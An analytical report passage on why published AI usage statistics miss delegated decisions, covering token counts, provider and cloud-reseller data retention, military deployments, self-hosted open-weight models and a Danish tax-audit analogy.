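Over the summer of 2025, requests for information fell from 38% to 33% of prompts, while requests to refine existing content rose from just under 22% to 28.5%. Counts and colleagues interpret this as a sign that Copilot is becoming more deeply involved in people's work, but it could equally mean that Copilot is becoming less involved in their decisions. An official who asks for information about a rule may let the answer change her ruling, but if she asks Copilot to polish a letter she has already written, she has probably already decided.

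### What tokens measure

Providers often measure how heavily organisations rely on AI by counting output tokens, the text that models generate. The August 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that agents produced 64% of enterprise customers' combined ChatGPT and Codex output tokens in June. Codex is OpenAI's agent for programming and, increasingly, other office work. Chatterji and colleagues analysed data up to March, when ChatGPT still produced the overwhelming majority of enterprise output. Agents therefore seem to have overtaken chat within about three months, unless the two analyses covered very different customers.

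Agents can account for most tokens but only a small share of tasks, because they generate a lot of text as they work. If an average agent task took 20 times as many output tokens as an average chat task, agents' 64% of the tokens would represent only about 8% of the tasks (0.032 / (0.032 + 0.36), where 0.032 is 0.64 / 20 and 0.36 is chat's share of the tokens).

OpenAI also ranks its enterprise customers each month by output tokens per active user. In June the top tenth, which it calls frontier firms, generated 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as typical firms (those between the 45th and 55th percentiles), up from 2.6 times in January. The ratio was highest in information and technology, at 11.7, and lowest in manufacturing, at 5.3. Because the ranking averages output over active users, a firm where five programmers run agents all day can outrank one where thousands of staff ask for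 advice on every case.

The number of people using Codex each week grew 108-fold in legal work and 41-fold in recruiting between February and the summer, compared with fivefold in engineering. The starting numbers were probably small, since few lawyers would have used a programming agent in February. The growth still shows agents spreading into work where a mistake can lose someone a job or a legal claim. OpenAI also offers enterprise customers a benchmark that compares their use with that of others, so it can produce such figures for individual organisations, at least when the customer asks.

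OpenAI acknowledges that tokens are an imperfect measure of business value, because a short response can be very useful and a long one may add little. They are a worse measure of influence over decisions. Suppose the disability ministry shortens its template so that the model returns only "grant" or "refuse", and officials accept every answer. A year's 10,000 claims would then produce roughly 10,000 output tokens. If the ministry's policy unit also asked for a 7,500-word report on the future of disability benefits, and nobody read it, that report would produce about as many tokens as all the claims combined.

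Some models also generate hidden reasoning before they answer. If the provider counts that text, the recorded token total for the rulings would be higher. The total would still depend on how much the model reasoned about each file, so long reasoning about a trivial question would count for more than a quick answer about someone's income.

In Anthropic's June data, work conversations about better-paid occupations tended to use more tokens, though there were large exceptions. Marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and conversations about their tasks used roughly 2.5 times as many tokens. But pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, and conversations about their tasks used only about a twentieth as many tokens. A pharmacist may need only a short answer, such as whether two drugs are safe together, even though a patient's health may depend on it.

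Across types of output, average autonomy and typical token use rose together, with a correlation of 0.68. An app scores high on both because it requires many choices and a lot of code. A one-word ruling scores low on both, so combining the two measures would do little to reveal the ministry's delegation.

It is also unclear whether token use tracks how well a company performs. In the ChatGPT Enterprise data, the companies with the heaviest use tended to have higher revenue and market value per employee. But once Chatterji and colleagues controlled for size, assets and industry, companies with higher revenue per employee did not later use clearly more tokens per employee (estimated coefficient 0.036, standard error 0.094). Even a strong relationship would have shown only that successful companies generate a lot of text with AI, not whether that text changed their decisions.

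The ratio of input to output would be a better clue. Across the tasks that Appel and colleagues studied, a 1% longer input went with a 0.38% longer output, so doubling the input would lengthen the output by about 30%. The ministry's requests would be very different, with thousands of them each containing dozens of pages and returning one word. An investigator could search for such requests without reading any of the files. The search would also find software that filters spam or sorts emails, so someone would still have to find out what the one-word answers were for.

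### Records of what happened next

The ministry's rulings and its unread report differ in what happened after the model answered, which a tool call sometimes records. Suppose the case software gives the model a function that changes the status of a claim. The model returns the function's name, the claim number and the word "refused". The ministry's software runs the function and sends the result back to the model. If the log contains the call and a confirmation that the status changed, with no approval in between, that is good evidence that the model's answer became the decision. The unread report would leave no tool call, or at most one that saved a file.

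Even a confirmed call can be misleading, because software under test may return the same confirmation without affecting a real claim. Anthropic had this problem in its study of tool calls. It could not determine whether the financial trades some agents ordered took place, and it believes many of the apparent data thefts in the sample were security tests.

The ministry's own case system could settle the question if it recorded when the model's answer on each claim arrived, when an official opened the file, and who changed the status. If claims changed status within a second of the answer, no official could have read them first. If an official opened each file but signed after 20 seconds, she probably read little more than the recommendation. The ministry's document system could show whether anyone opened the report, and a later policy paper might reuse its wording. An auditor with both sets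 of records would also need a shared claim or request number to match each answer to what followed.

An agent's orchestration code, the software that runs it, is another source of evidence. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes scoring an agent's autonomy from this code, without running the agent on a task. An auditor examining the ministry could use the code to check whether a refusal letter can go out before an official clicks "approve". To find out whether the officials are making the decisions themselves, the auditor would still need to give them some wrong recommendations and count how many they overturn.

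## Use that published statistics leave out: contracts, resellers and closed networks

A provider's published figures cover only requests that it receives, is allowed to analyse and chooses to report on. The disability ministry's use of AI could be left out for any of these reasons. If its case software uses Claude through Amazon, Anthropic may never receive the files. If the ministry buys from Anthropic directly under a contract that forbids storage, Anthropic processes each file but keeps nothing to study afterwards. If officials have enterprise chat accounts, Anthropic's software may analyse their conversations and show the results only to the ministry's managers.

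### What each series covers

Each of the main published series covers only some products.

| Series | Products included | Products left out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's individual Signals data | ChatGPT Free, Go, Plus and Pro | Enterprise accounts, Codex, the API |
| OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* | ChatGPT and Codex at enterprise customers; API use only as a ranking of industries | Individual plans |
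| Anthropic's Economic Index, June 2026 | Chat, Cowork, Claude Code, and API traffic sent directly to Anthropic | API traffic through resellers |
| Anthropic's samples for outside researchers, spring 2026 | Chat and Claude Code on Free, Pro and Max plans | Team, Enterprise and API customers |
| Microsoft's Copilot study, 2025–26 | M365 Copilot Chat | Schools and universities, customers whose data must stay in the EU, AI features inside documents and emails |

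None of these series covers Amazon Bedrock. Nobody can add them up either, because OpenAI's individual data give shares of messages while its enterprise data are mostly token counts. The main text of Anthropic's June report doesn't specify whether its chat data include Team and Enterprise accounts, so readers can't tell whether chats from a ministry's own accounts would be included.

Published statistics can also leave out many users of a product they cover. For a study by METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic drew Claude Code sessions only from consumers who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models. Someone who handles other people's medical files would probably have refused.

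The use that published statistics leave out probably differs from the use they include. InfoQ credits Bedrock's success with procurement and legal departments to a guarantee that model developers never saw customers' data. In June 2026, Anthropic required Bedrock customers to share prompts from its newest models. InfoQ quoted a German practitioner who called this a deal breaker, and another who could not legally share health data without a further contract. These are only a few online comments, but they suggest that organisations with sensitive files favour routes that leave the provider with no record.

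If so, published figures would understate the uses that matter most here. Suppose requests to rule on somebody's case make up 2% of a provider's direct API traffic and 6% of its traffic through resellers, and each route carries half the traffic. The true share is 4%, twice what the provider would report from direct traffic alone. If some of the resellers' customers then switched to buying directly, the published share would rise even though nobody had delegated any new decisions to AI.

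### Renting a model from a cloud company

In ordinary resale, a cloud company runs the model on its own machines, and the model's developer has no access to them. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that AWS keeps each developer's models in a dedicated account that the developer cannot access. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell versions of Claude that Anthropic runs itself.

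| Product | Who runs it | Who may store and read prompts | What the developer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS stores all traffic to Fable models for up to 30 days, and its staff may read flagged requests | No prompts or replies |
| OpenAI models on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS stores flagged traffic for up to 30 days, for automated checks | No prompts or replies |
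| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic | Prompts and replies |
| Claude on Google Cloud, "Google managed" | Google | Google stores traffic to the most capable models for up to 30 days, and its staff may read flagged prompts | Google's and Anthropic's documents conflict |
| Claude on Google Cloud, "Anthropic managed" | Anthropic | Anthropic | Prompts and replies |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic | Prompts and replies |
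| OpenAI models in Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | Microsoft may store flagged samples for its own staff to read | No prompts or replies |

The product names are easy to confuse. If the ministry's register entry read "Claude, supplied through AWS", Anthropic might receive every disability file or none, so an auditor would have to ask for the exact product. Even where Anthropic receives the text, it's unclear whether its Economic Index counts the traffic, since the index covers API requests "routed directly through Anthropic" and these customers buy through a cloud company.

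Foundry customers can have Claude hosted on Microsoft's machines or on Anthropic's, but Anthropic operates the service in both cases, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that content flagged by Anthropic's automatic safeguards can leave Microsoft's cloud for review by Anthropic. The article also quotes a Reddit user who works with Dutch financial firms and says that one client, a big Dutch bank, does not allow Claude through Foundry because of how the service processes data. If the bank used Claude through Bedrock instead, Anthropic would not see what the bank asked.

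AWS's terms, as reproduced by the contract-tracking site ConductAtlas (2026), still let AWS give a developer information about a customer's use of its model on Bedrock, as long as that information excludes the customer's content. Since June 2026 AWS may also tell Anthropic when a request carries a label from one of Anthropic's own products, such as Claude Code. Anthropic could therefore estimate how much Claude Code is used through Bedrock. Requests from the ministry's case software, which another firm makes, would carry no such label, so at most Anthropic might learn that some customer sends a lot of requests.

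Google's position is less clear. Google Cloud offers both kinds of Claude, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that content from the version Google manages stays in Google's environment. But Google Cloud's abuse-monitoring policy requires customers who want Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to share their prompts and replies with Anthropic. Google may not have updated this requirement, since it names only those two models, not their successors, and AWS had the same rule when those models launched in June. The policy also says that "Google and Model Providers" both run automated tools on the logs, so Anthropic's software might scan the text without Anthropic's staff receiving it.

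An auditor would also need to know which terms applied on the day of a request. By early September 2026, ConductAtlas had recorded 13 material changes to AWS's terms in 115 days.

### Text that the provider deletes or may not study

A customer with zero data retention still sends Anthropic every file, but its requests can't appear in a sample drawn the following month. Customers have to ask for this arrangement, and Anthropic enables it separately for each organisation.

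Anthropic also lists a good many exceptions, and several could apply to the ministry:

- Officials' chats in Team and Enterprise accounts don't qualify at all.
- If the case software saves up the day's claims and sends them overnight as a batch, Anthropic keeps the batch for 29 days. The system doesn't block such requests, so the ministry could believe it had zero retention while leaving a month of files on record.
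- If the software uses a feature that forces Claude's answer into a fixed structure, Anthropic keeps the structure for up to 24 hours after its last use. The ministry's might be a field that accepts only "grant" or "refuse". Anthropic would then briefly hold evidence that someone's software wants a verdict, with no file attached.
- If Anthropic's safety systems flag a session, the company may keep the text for up to two years. A routine benefits ruling looks nothing like a cyberattack and would seldom trigger this.

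Anthropic's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos series, require 30 days of storage unless the company expressly agrees otherwise. Under the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards program, AWS lets some large customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention until the end of 2026. The storage rule depends on how much harm the model could do if misused, not on what a customer uses it to decide. Checking a claim against written rules doesn't need the strongest model. If the ministry used the older Opus 4.8 on Bedrock, AWS would keep nothing, whatever settings the ministry chose, so a decision about someone's income could leave less of a record than a programmer's routine request to Fable.

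A provider that stores the text still isn't free to study it. When Anthropic stores requests to these models for business customers with retention turned on, its staff can't read them by default. A small group of approved reviewers can gain access, for example after an automated flag, and the system logs each access. Google keeps its logs of the most capable outside models only to monitor abuse. Its current terms don't permit it to use those logs to count how many public bodies ask for rulings on individual claims.

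A provider could classify requests without storing them. Microsoft lets approved customers turn off storage and human review of their prompts, but its automated systems, including AI models, may still check each prompt for abuse as it arrives. A provider could use the same technique to count each "request for a ruling on a person's claim" and then discard the text. But nobody could later check whether the label was right, and when a use is rare, misclassified requests can make up most of the count even if the error rate is small.

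Token counts might also remain after a provider deletes requests and replies, because it presumably keeps their lengths to bill its customers. Thousands of long files that each got a one-word answer would still stand out in the billing data.

### Analysis that only the customer sees

In October 2026 Anthropic began offering enterprise customers a way to study their own staff's conversations with Claude. An administrator picks a team and a date range, and Claude analyses a sample of the team's transcripts, groups them into types of work, and lists what each type produced and cost (Anthropic, *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise*, 2026). An engineer at Wix, which makes website-building software, says each of the company's reports draws on tens of thousands of sessions.

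The ministry's managers could run such a report on the officials who handle disability claims. If it showed several thousand recommendations under "assessing eligibility", the managers would know that the register entry about drafting support was out of date, but they would have no duty to Anthropic to correct it. Anthropic states that the reports are not for judging individual employees. That restriction may make staff less inclined to hide their use, but it also means the reports won't identify an official who has stopped reading the files.

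OpenAI likewise gives its enterprise benchmarks to the customer. Both companies choose for commercial reasons not to make the results public. They have good reason, since few businesses would buy a chat product from a company that published their internal habits.

### Many customers behind one account

Shopify, which provides software for online shops, has an AI assistant called Sidekick. Google Cloud quotes Shopify's director of applied AI as saying that Claude on Google's platform helps the company serve "millions of merchants" through Sidekick. A merchant who asks Sidekick which product to drop deals only with Shopify and needs no account with Google or Anthropic.

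A supplier's account can hide public bodies' use in the same way. If the firm that makes the ministry's case software served 30 public bodies through one API account, the provider would see a single heavy customer in the software industry. Any breakdown by industry would count the 30 bodies' rulings as a software company's work. Their use might also be left out of published statistics because it comes from too few accounts to meet the minimum for publication. OpenAI's ranking wouldn't help, because government isn't one of the eight industries it lists.

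A router, another layer between provider and user, gives its customers one account and one request format, and passes each request to the model they choose. LLM Gateway's *Azure Anthropic Provider*, a router's page about Claude on Microsoft's cloud, lists no logging of prompts and zero days of retention. It also marks a "safety identifier" as forwarded. This is typically a code for one user that lets a provider spot repeated misuse without learning the person's name. If the router passes on a separate code for each user, the provider can count the users behind the router's account but can't tell that one of them works for a ministry.

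Some tools could restore the missing names. Anthropic's user profiles feature lets a business customer describe its own customers to Anthropic. The profiles contain no prompts, and Anthropic keeps them until the business deletes them. On Bedrock, an application maker can label every request with, for example, a team or project name, and then sort its usage by label. AWS extended this feature in May 2026 (*Amazon Bedrock expands support for request-level usage attribution*, 2026). If the case-software firm labelled each request with the name of the public body and switched logging on, it could count the files for every ministry it serves.

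The firm probably knows most of this already, because it wrote the template and invoices each public body. An auditor who wanted to know how many offices ask a model to answer "grant" or "refuse" would learn more by asking the firm for its template and client list than by asking Anthropic. The auditor would first have to find the firm, and a provider's records could help, because the firm is the only party in the chain named on the account with the provider or cloud company.

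### Government and classified networks

Providers and the US military have given different accounts of whether a provider can see how the military uses its models. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April 2026 that it has no visibility into its technology, and no "kill switch", once the Pentagon has deployed it. An Associated Press report on the filing, carried by Newsday (2026), adds that Anthropic said it could not manipulate Claude on classified military networks.

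Anthropic had a motive to stress its lack of access, because the government had called it a risk to military supply chains and its lawyers were trying to show that it could not interfere with operations. Still, the claim fits what outsiders know about the arrangement. Claude reached classified users through a partnership with Palantir, a data-analysis company. Built In reports that the dispute came to a head after it emerged that the Pentagon had used Claude in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, a use that no published usage series could have revealed.

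OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a very different arrangement with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The company's models run only in the cloud, on classified networks, with safety software that OpenAI controls. The company said this would let it "independently verify" that the military was respecting OpenAI's limits, including by running and updating classifiers, with security-cleared OpenAI staff involved. The agreement does not cover intelligence agencies such as the NSA, which would need a new one.

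One of OpenAI's limits, which rules out "high-stakes automated decisions", concerns the same problem as the ministry's. The contract bars the system from taking over high-stakes decisions that require a human's approval under existing law or policy. A classifier could detect that someone had asked the model for such a decision, but not what an officer did with the reply. OpenAI also had reason to emphasise its oversight, because it was presenting its contract as safer than Anthropic's original one, and it was describing a system it had not yet deployed.

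The two companies' statements can both be true, because how much a provider sees depends on how it delivers the model. The government objected to closer access for Anthropic, arguing in court that letting the company into the department's warfighting infrastructure would "introduce unacceptable risk", as quoted by TribLive. Even where a provider has access, its cleared staff could not publish what they saw. Through its arrangement, OpenAI might learn that the military was handing over decisions to AI, but voters and most legislators would have to rely on the department's own account.

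### How the ministry could vanish by following the rules

A disability ministry's use of Claude could go missing from Anthropic's statistics even if the ministry never downloads a model or disguises anything. The ministry buys case software from an approved supplier, so the account is in the supplier's name. The supplier already keeps its systems on Amazon's cloud and rents Claude through Bedrock, so Anthropic receives no text. Because the files contain medical histories, the ministry's data-protection officer insists that nobody keep copies, and the supplier picks a model that Amazon can run without storing anything. A few years later the government moves all its benefit systems to a closed network, and even the volume of requests is no longer visible.

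Each of these choices protects applicants, whose diagnoses would otherwise be stored on several companies' servers. But together they mean that an applicant who wants to know who refused her claim has only the records the ministry and its supplier have kept.

When an official breaks the rules and pastes a file into her personal Claude account, that use is much easier to detect in aggregate statistics than use of the approved software, because Anthropic and OpenAI study individual accounts most often. She might do this with a few dozen files a year. The approved software handles all 10,000 claims, and none of them would appear in the published statistics.

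## Self-hosted open-weight models

The disability ministry could also stop sending its files to outside companies by running an open-weight model itself. Developers of these models, such as Alibaba with Qwen and OpenAI with GPT-OSS, publish the weights (the numbers a model learned in training), so anyone can download and run the model.

A ministry technician would probably download Qwen's files from Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, and load them onto a server in the ministry's building. She would then change an address in the case software's settings so that it sent the disability files to that server. Alibaba would not learn that the ministry was using Qwen, and Hugging Face would know only that somebody had downloaded the model. The server could log every disability file and every answer, but the ministry would decide whether to keep a log and when to delete it.

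The server wouldn't need an internet connection. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that China's military has sought to use models from four of the country's developers on an isolated network. Smaller models can run on a laptop or phone, as *China's AI Heist* points out, so an official could consult one about a claim without leaving a record even on the ministry's own systems.

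### Rented open-weight models

Many organisations run open-weight models on other companies' hardware. They may rent machines from a cloud company and install the model themselves, or pay a hosting company such as Fireworks or Together AI for each request. The model's developer receives no usage records in either case, but the cloud or hosting company may hold some.

| Where the model runs | Who can log the text | What an outside company can normally see |
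|---|---|---|
| The ministry's own server | The ministry | That somebody downloaded the model, and that somebody bought the hardware |
| Cloud machines that the ministry rents and manages | The ministry | The cloud company sees the customer, the type of machine, the hours and the volume of data |
| A hosting company's service | The host and the ministry | The host sees the account, model, time and number of tokens, and the text if it keeps it |

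It can be hard to tell which arrangement a company has. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on a US service provider's infrastructure, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb may be renting machines, in which case only Airbnb would normally have the text, or using a model that the provider hosts, in which case the provider could log the text too.

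### Why downloads are not use

Downloads are the easiest thing for outsiders to count. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026 the models had 2.04 billion downloads, six times as many as a year earlier, and Chinese models accounted for 1.15 billion of them.

Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download, even one from a script. A programmer whose automated tests fetch a small model 50 times every working day would add about 12,500 downloads a year without using the model for anything. The ministry would add one download and then use the model on 10,000 claims a year. Its supplier might add none, because cloud companies keep their own copies of popular models. About 75% of downloads are of small models (those with fewer than 10 billion parameters), which automated tests fetch most often.

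*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used Hugging Face's internal records, so it could remove duplicate downloads. Removing them helps with the programmer's tests, but it can't show how much anyone used a model after downloading it once.

Downloads and use can differ widely. Meta's Llama models were still second in total downloads in March 2026, but their share of open-model traffic on OpenRouter, a large router, fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August 2025. The data cover only each month's ten most-used open models, so "zero" means that no Llama model made the list. A model from the Chinese company Xiaomi reached 27.2% of that traffic within about a month of its release without a matching rise in downloads. Lambert and Brand still find that downloads and other measures of adoption are strongly correlated overall. Downloads are therefore a reasonable guide to which developers'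 models are becoming more widely adopted, but a poor guide to how much any organisation uses a model.

Even a simple share of downloads depends on which models researchers count. Bot Mutiny reports that two US House committees put Chinese models at 41% of downloads on the leading repository over the preceding year. In Lambert and Brand's data, Chinese models account for 62% of the downloads added between March 2025 and March 2026. The periods differ, but the choice of models probably explains more of the gap, because Lambert and Brand leave out image generators and other systems that don't produce text.

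### Router and hosting data

Routers record actual requests. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed metadata on more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter. By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens. That share has since reached 71.7%, according to SnipVote's *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (2026), a summary of a Hugging Face announcement. On a router run by the web-hosting company Vercel, open-weight models processed 56% of tokens in August 2026, according to Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026).

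These figures include no self-hosted use, because a router forwards requests to models that other companies host. Tokens processed on the ministry's server would be missing from both the open-weight count and the total.

Router customers are also unusual. People choose a router to switch between models and compare prices, which suits independent developers and small companies looking for the cheapest model that works. A bank with an Anthropic contract has little need for one. More than half of the open-weight use in the OpenRouter study was roleplay and storytelling, and government offices are unlikely to use models in the same way. Aubakirova and colleagues call OpenRouter a representative lens on AI use, but they acknowledge that their data exclude enterprise use and locally hosted models.

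Measuring usage by tokens also makes cheap models look more important than measuring it by spending would. SnipVote puts the average price of open-weight models at about a quarter of the average for closed models. At that ratio, the open-weight models' 71.7% share of tokens would be only about 39% of spending.

Hosting companies handle much more open-weight traffic than routers do. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Fireworks serves more than 40 trillion tokens a day on models its customers have customised, which is only part of its business. OpenRouter, the best-documented source of data on open-weight use, carried 210 trillion tokens in the week to November 22, or 30 trillion a day, for open and closed models together (Yicai Global, *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*).

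Hosts have disclosed little beyond such totals, and they have a commercial reason to publicise large totals. Lambert calls all existing measures of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". Amazon and Microsoft probably also host a lot of open-weight use, but he has not seen either company report it separately.

### What developers report

Surveys can reach people who run models on their own machines. In a 2026 survey of software developers for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed models. These three groups add up to 100%, so the percentages describe only developers who already use AI models.

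Open models were 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to reach production, meaning use in a finished product or service. The 79% therefore includes engineers who have only tried a model such as Qwen on a laptop, and whose employers may never adopt it. The headline figures also combine rented and self-hosted models. Mozilla, which promotes open-source AI, attributes the production gap to a lack of good tools rather than to weak models. About a quarter of respondents named computing costs as a challenge, and nearly as many named the difficulty of deploying and hosting the models.

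Other estimates come with no method. The News' *China’s open source dominance threatens US AI lead* repeats a claim that around 80% of US AI startups use Chinese open models, and attributes it only to "some estimates". Readers can't compare that figure with Mozilla's without knowing who was asked or whether one experiment counts as use.

### What Congress learned by asking

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They concluded that the models were already widely used but that much of this use was "hard to track". In the foreword, the two committees explain that a company can download a model once, adapt and rename it, and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

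The committees examined three companies as illustrations:

- **Airbnb** uses one Qwen model in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day.
- **DoorDash**, the food delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, embedded in a larger system, could take six months.
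- **Anysphere**, which makes the coding tool Cursor, sold a model called Composer 2 under its own name. It had built Composer 2 on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which became public only after an independent developer identified the original.

Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them. IANS points out that spending figures can therefore be a poor measure of how widely companies use the technology. Alibaba could not have counted Airbnb's daily summaries either.

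The committees got most of their details from the companies, which handed over documents and briefed staff. These details are still self-reported, although misleading Congress is riskier than leaving a survey question blank. An auditor investigating the ministry's self-hosted model would need similar powers to demand documents, and would first have to suspect that the model existed.

The inquiry focused on the models' origins, data and training, and on whether the United States offers good enough alternatives, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the inquiry's 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The chairs therefore had no reason to look for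 companies that run American or European models on their own servers, though those companies' use is just as hard to track.

One recommendation, an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product, could help with undisclosed delegation. The ministry would know that its case software contained Qwen, but not that the software uses Qwen to answer "grant" or "refuse". The Trump administration has considered a narrower rule that would make companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Officials hoped that publicity would discourage the practice. Such a rule would give companies a new reason to hide which model they use, and would not tell the public what the model decides.

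### The gap between open and closed models

Providers' records would miss little important work if open-weight models were much worse than closed ones, because few organisations would use them for it. The performance gap now depends heavily on the task. Amazon released its first open-weight model, Ergo, on December 1, 2026. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks and Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%. Ergo averaged $1.41 per task, about 10% less than Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Amazon (2026). Closed models cost about four times as much per token on average, according to SnipVote.

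Amazon also compared Ergo with other leading models. This table gives the best open and closed scores on six of the tests.

| Test | Best open-weight model | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's coding tasks | Ergo, 65.4 | Claude Opus 5.5, 85.3 |
| Amazon's very long tasks | Ergo, 20.5 | Claude Fable 5.2, 72.6 |
| DeepSWE (coding) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 77.9 | Claude Fable 5.2, 75.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 35.7 | Claude Fable 5.2, 70.2 |
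| AutomationBench-AA (professional work) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 73.3 | Claude Fable 5.2, 76.4 |
| GDPval-AA 1.0 (professional work) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 89.0 | Claude Opus 5.5, 90.8 |

Closed models are far ahead on very long tasks and scientific work. The gap is no more than about three points on the two tests of professional work, and checking one claim against written rules is closer to those tests than to days of independent programming. But nearly every model in Amazon's comparison scored between 80 and 91 on one of them, GDPval-AA, so that test may be too easy to separate them. In September, Mozilla reported a clear lead for the best closed model on a newer version of GDPval-AA. Mozilla also found closed models much better at retrieving facts from extremely long inputs, although a disability file is usually far shorter than the million tokens in that test.

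Mozilla estimates that open models match closed ones after about four months, so a ministry that was satisfied with the best closed model in the summer could probably get similar performance from an open one by the winter.

Running the strongest open models is harder than downloading them. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, so at one byte each the weights alone would fill about 1.1 terabytes of memory, more than any single AI chip holds. Amazon designed the model to run best on the company's own chips, and Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes TechCrunch as unsure how easily companies will manage Ergo themselves. As of September, Mozilla put the best model that fits on one server ten points below the overall leader on a widely used index of AI capability, and the best that fits on a single chip 23 points below.

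The ministry would have little financial reason to buy a server. Suppose each disability file has 40 pages of 500 words, or about 27,000 tokens, and the model returns a page of reasons. At the average open-weight prices that SnipVote gives, $0.28 per million input tokens and $1.62 per million output tokens, a host would charge about $86 to process all 10,000 claims. Because renting is so cheap at this scale, many small users will probably keep doing it, and their hosts will have records. An organisation that runs its own model for a small caseload is more likely to be doing so for confidentiality, which matters most when the files concern people's health, income or legal status. Self-hosted use, which leaves no outside record, may therefore include an unusually large share of sensitive decisions.

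### Records from computing suppliers

Companies that supply computing power could fill part of the gap. Of these, hosts have the best records, and OpenRouter's data suggest what those records might contain. For each request, OpenRouter logs the time, the model, the number of input and output tokens, and whether it involved tools. It uses billing addresses to estimate customers' locations. Like a closed model's provider, a host with similar logs could search for accounts that send thousands of long files and get short answers.

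OpenRouter has also tried to classify the content of prompts. Software reads up to the first 1,000 characters of about 0.25% of prompts, taken from customers who accept the analysis in return for a discount. If the ministry's supplier had agreed, the sample would include about 25 of the year's 10,000 claims. The classifier was built to recognise subjects, such as programming or roleplaying games. It would probably label the ministry's requests as health or law, even if the first 1,000 characters contained the whole instruction to the model. The published totals would then count those requests alongside questions from patients and students.

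A cloud company that only rents out machines knows less. Its bills show which customer rented which chips and for how long, but the customer could be using them to train a model, run one or forecast the weather. Chip makers sell largely to server makers and cloud companies, so their sales records often don't identify the organisation that uses the chips.

Supply records would be more useful for setting an upper limit on the use that providers can't see. If a country's chips could process ten times as many tokens as its providers and hosts reported, up to nine-tenths of its use could be missing from those reports. The actual share would be lower, since many chips would be idle or doing other work, but the gap would still be a reason not to treat a provider's statistics as covering the whole country.

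Like a token count, such a ceiling would be very weak evidence about decisions. If the ministry's server read 5,000 tokens a second, it would get through the files for the year's 10,000 disability claims in about 15 hours. A chip maker's records would look the same if the server spent those hours on unrelated work.

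## How hard it is to keep AI use out of provider records

A ministry that buys a server and hires someone to run an AI model on it can use AI for its rulings without leaving a record with any outside provider. Deployers can avoid any usage record, so the records prevent concealment only to the extent that avoiding them is difficult or expensive. Economists have studied a similar problem in taxation, where the tax office learns about some income from employers and banks and about the rest only from the taxpayer.

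### The Danish audit experiment

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, analysed an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. Random audits can show how common evasion is in the population, whereas ordinary audits can't, because they target suspicious returns. The next year, the authority sent randomly chosen people in both halves letters threatening an audit.

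The auditors found that taxpayers had failed to declare well under 1% of the income that third parties reported, but around 40% of the income that no third party reported. Evasion was modest overall because third parties report most Danish income.

Self-employed people have more opportunity to cheat than employees because they report more of their income themselves. They may also be more willing to cheat, but the effects of the letters suggest that opportunity is the main cause. The letters raised self-reported income and had no effect on income that third parties reported, presumably because people were already declaring nearly all of it. The auditors will have missed some cash wages that neither employer nor worker recorded, so the true evasion rate for wages was probably a little higher.

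If AI use worked the same way, the ministry's register entry would correspond to self-reported income, and the provider's log to the wages an employer reports.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Danish employers must report wages by law and they name the worker, whereas AI providers generally have no legal duty to report usage and do not name the worker. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys the rules in the European Union, the United States and Britain that single out AI models whose training used more than a set amount of computing power. None of these thresholds creates any duty concerning inference, which is the running of a model after training, and the American rule is no longer in force.

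Ansari also rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on inference, and finds that 15 of them rely on technology that major companies already use, though they are ready to use only if the deployer cooperates. None of the 20 was rated adequate against a state-level deployer with strong technical skills. The ratings are mostly one author's judgement, although a second rater gave the same rating for five of the seven that the two compared.

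Employers also benefit from reporting wages, because wages are a business cost that reduces their tax. A provider gets no similar benefit from reporting a customer, and could lose the customer.

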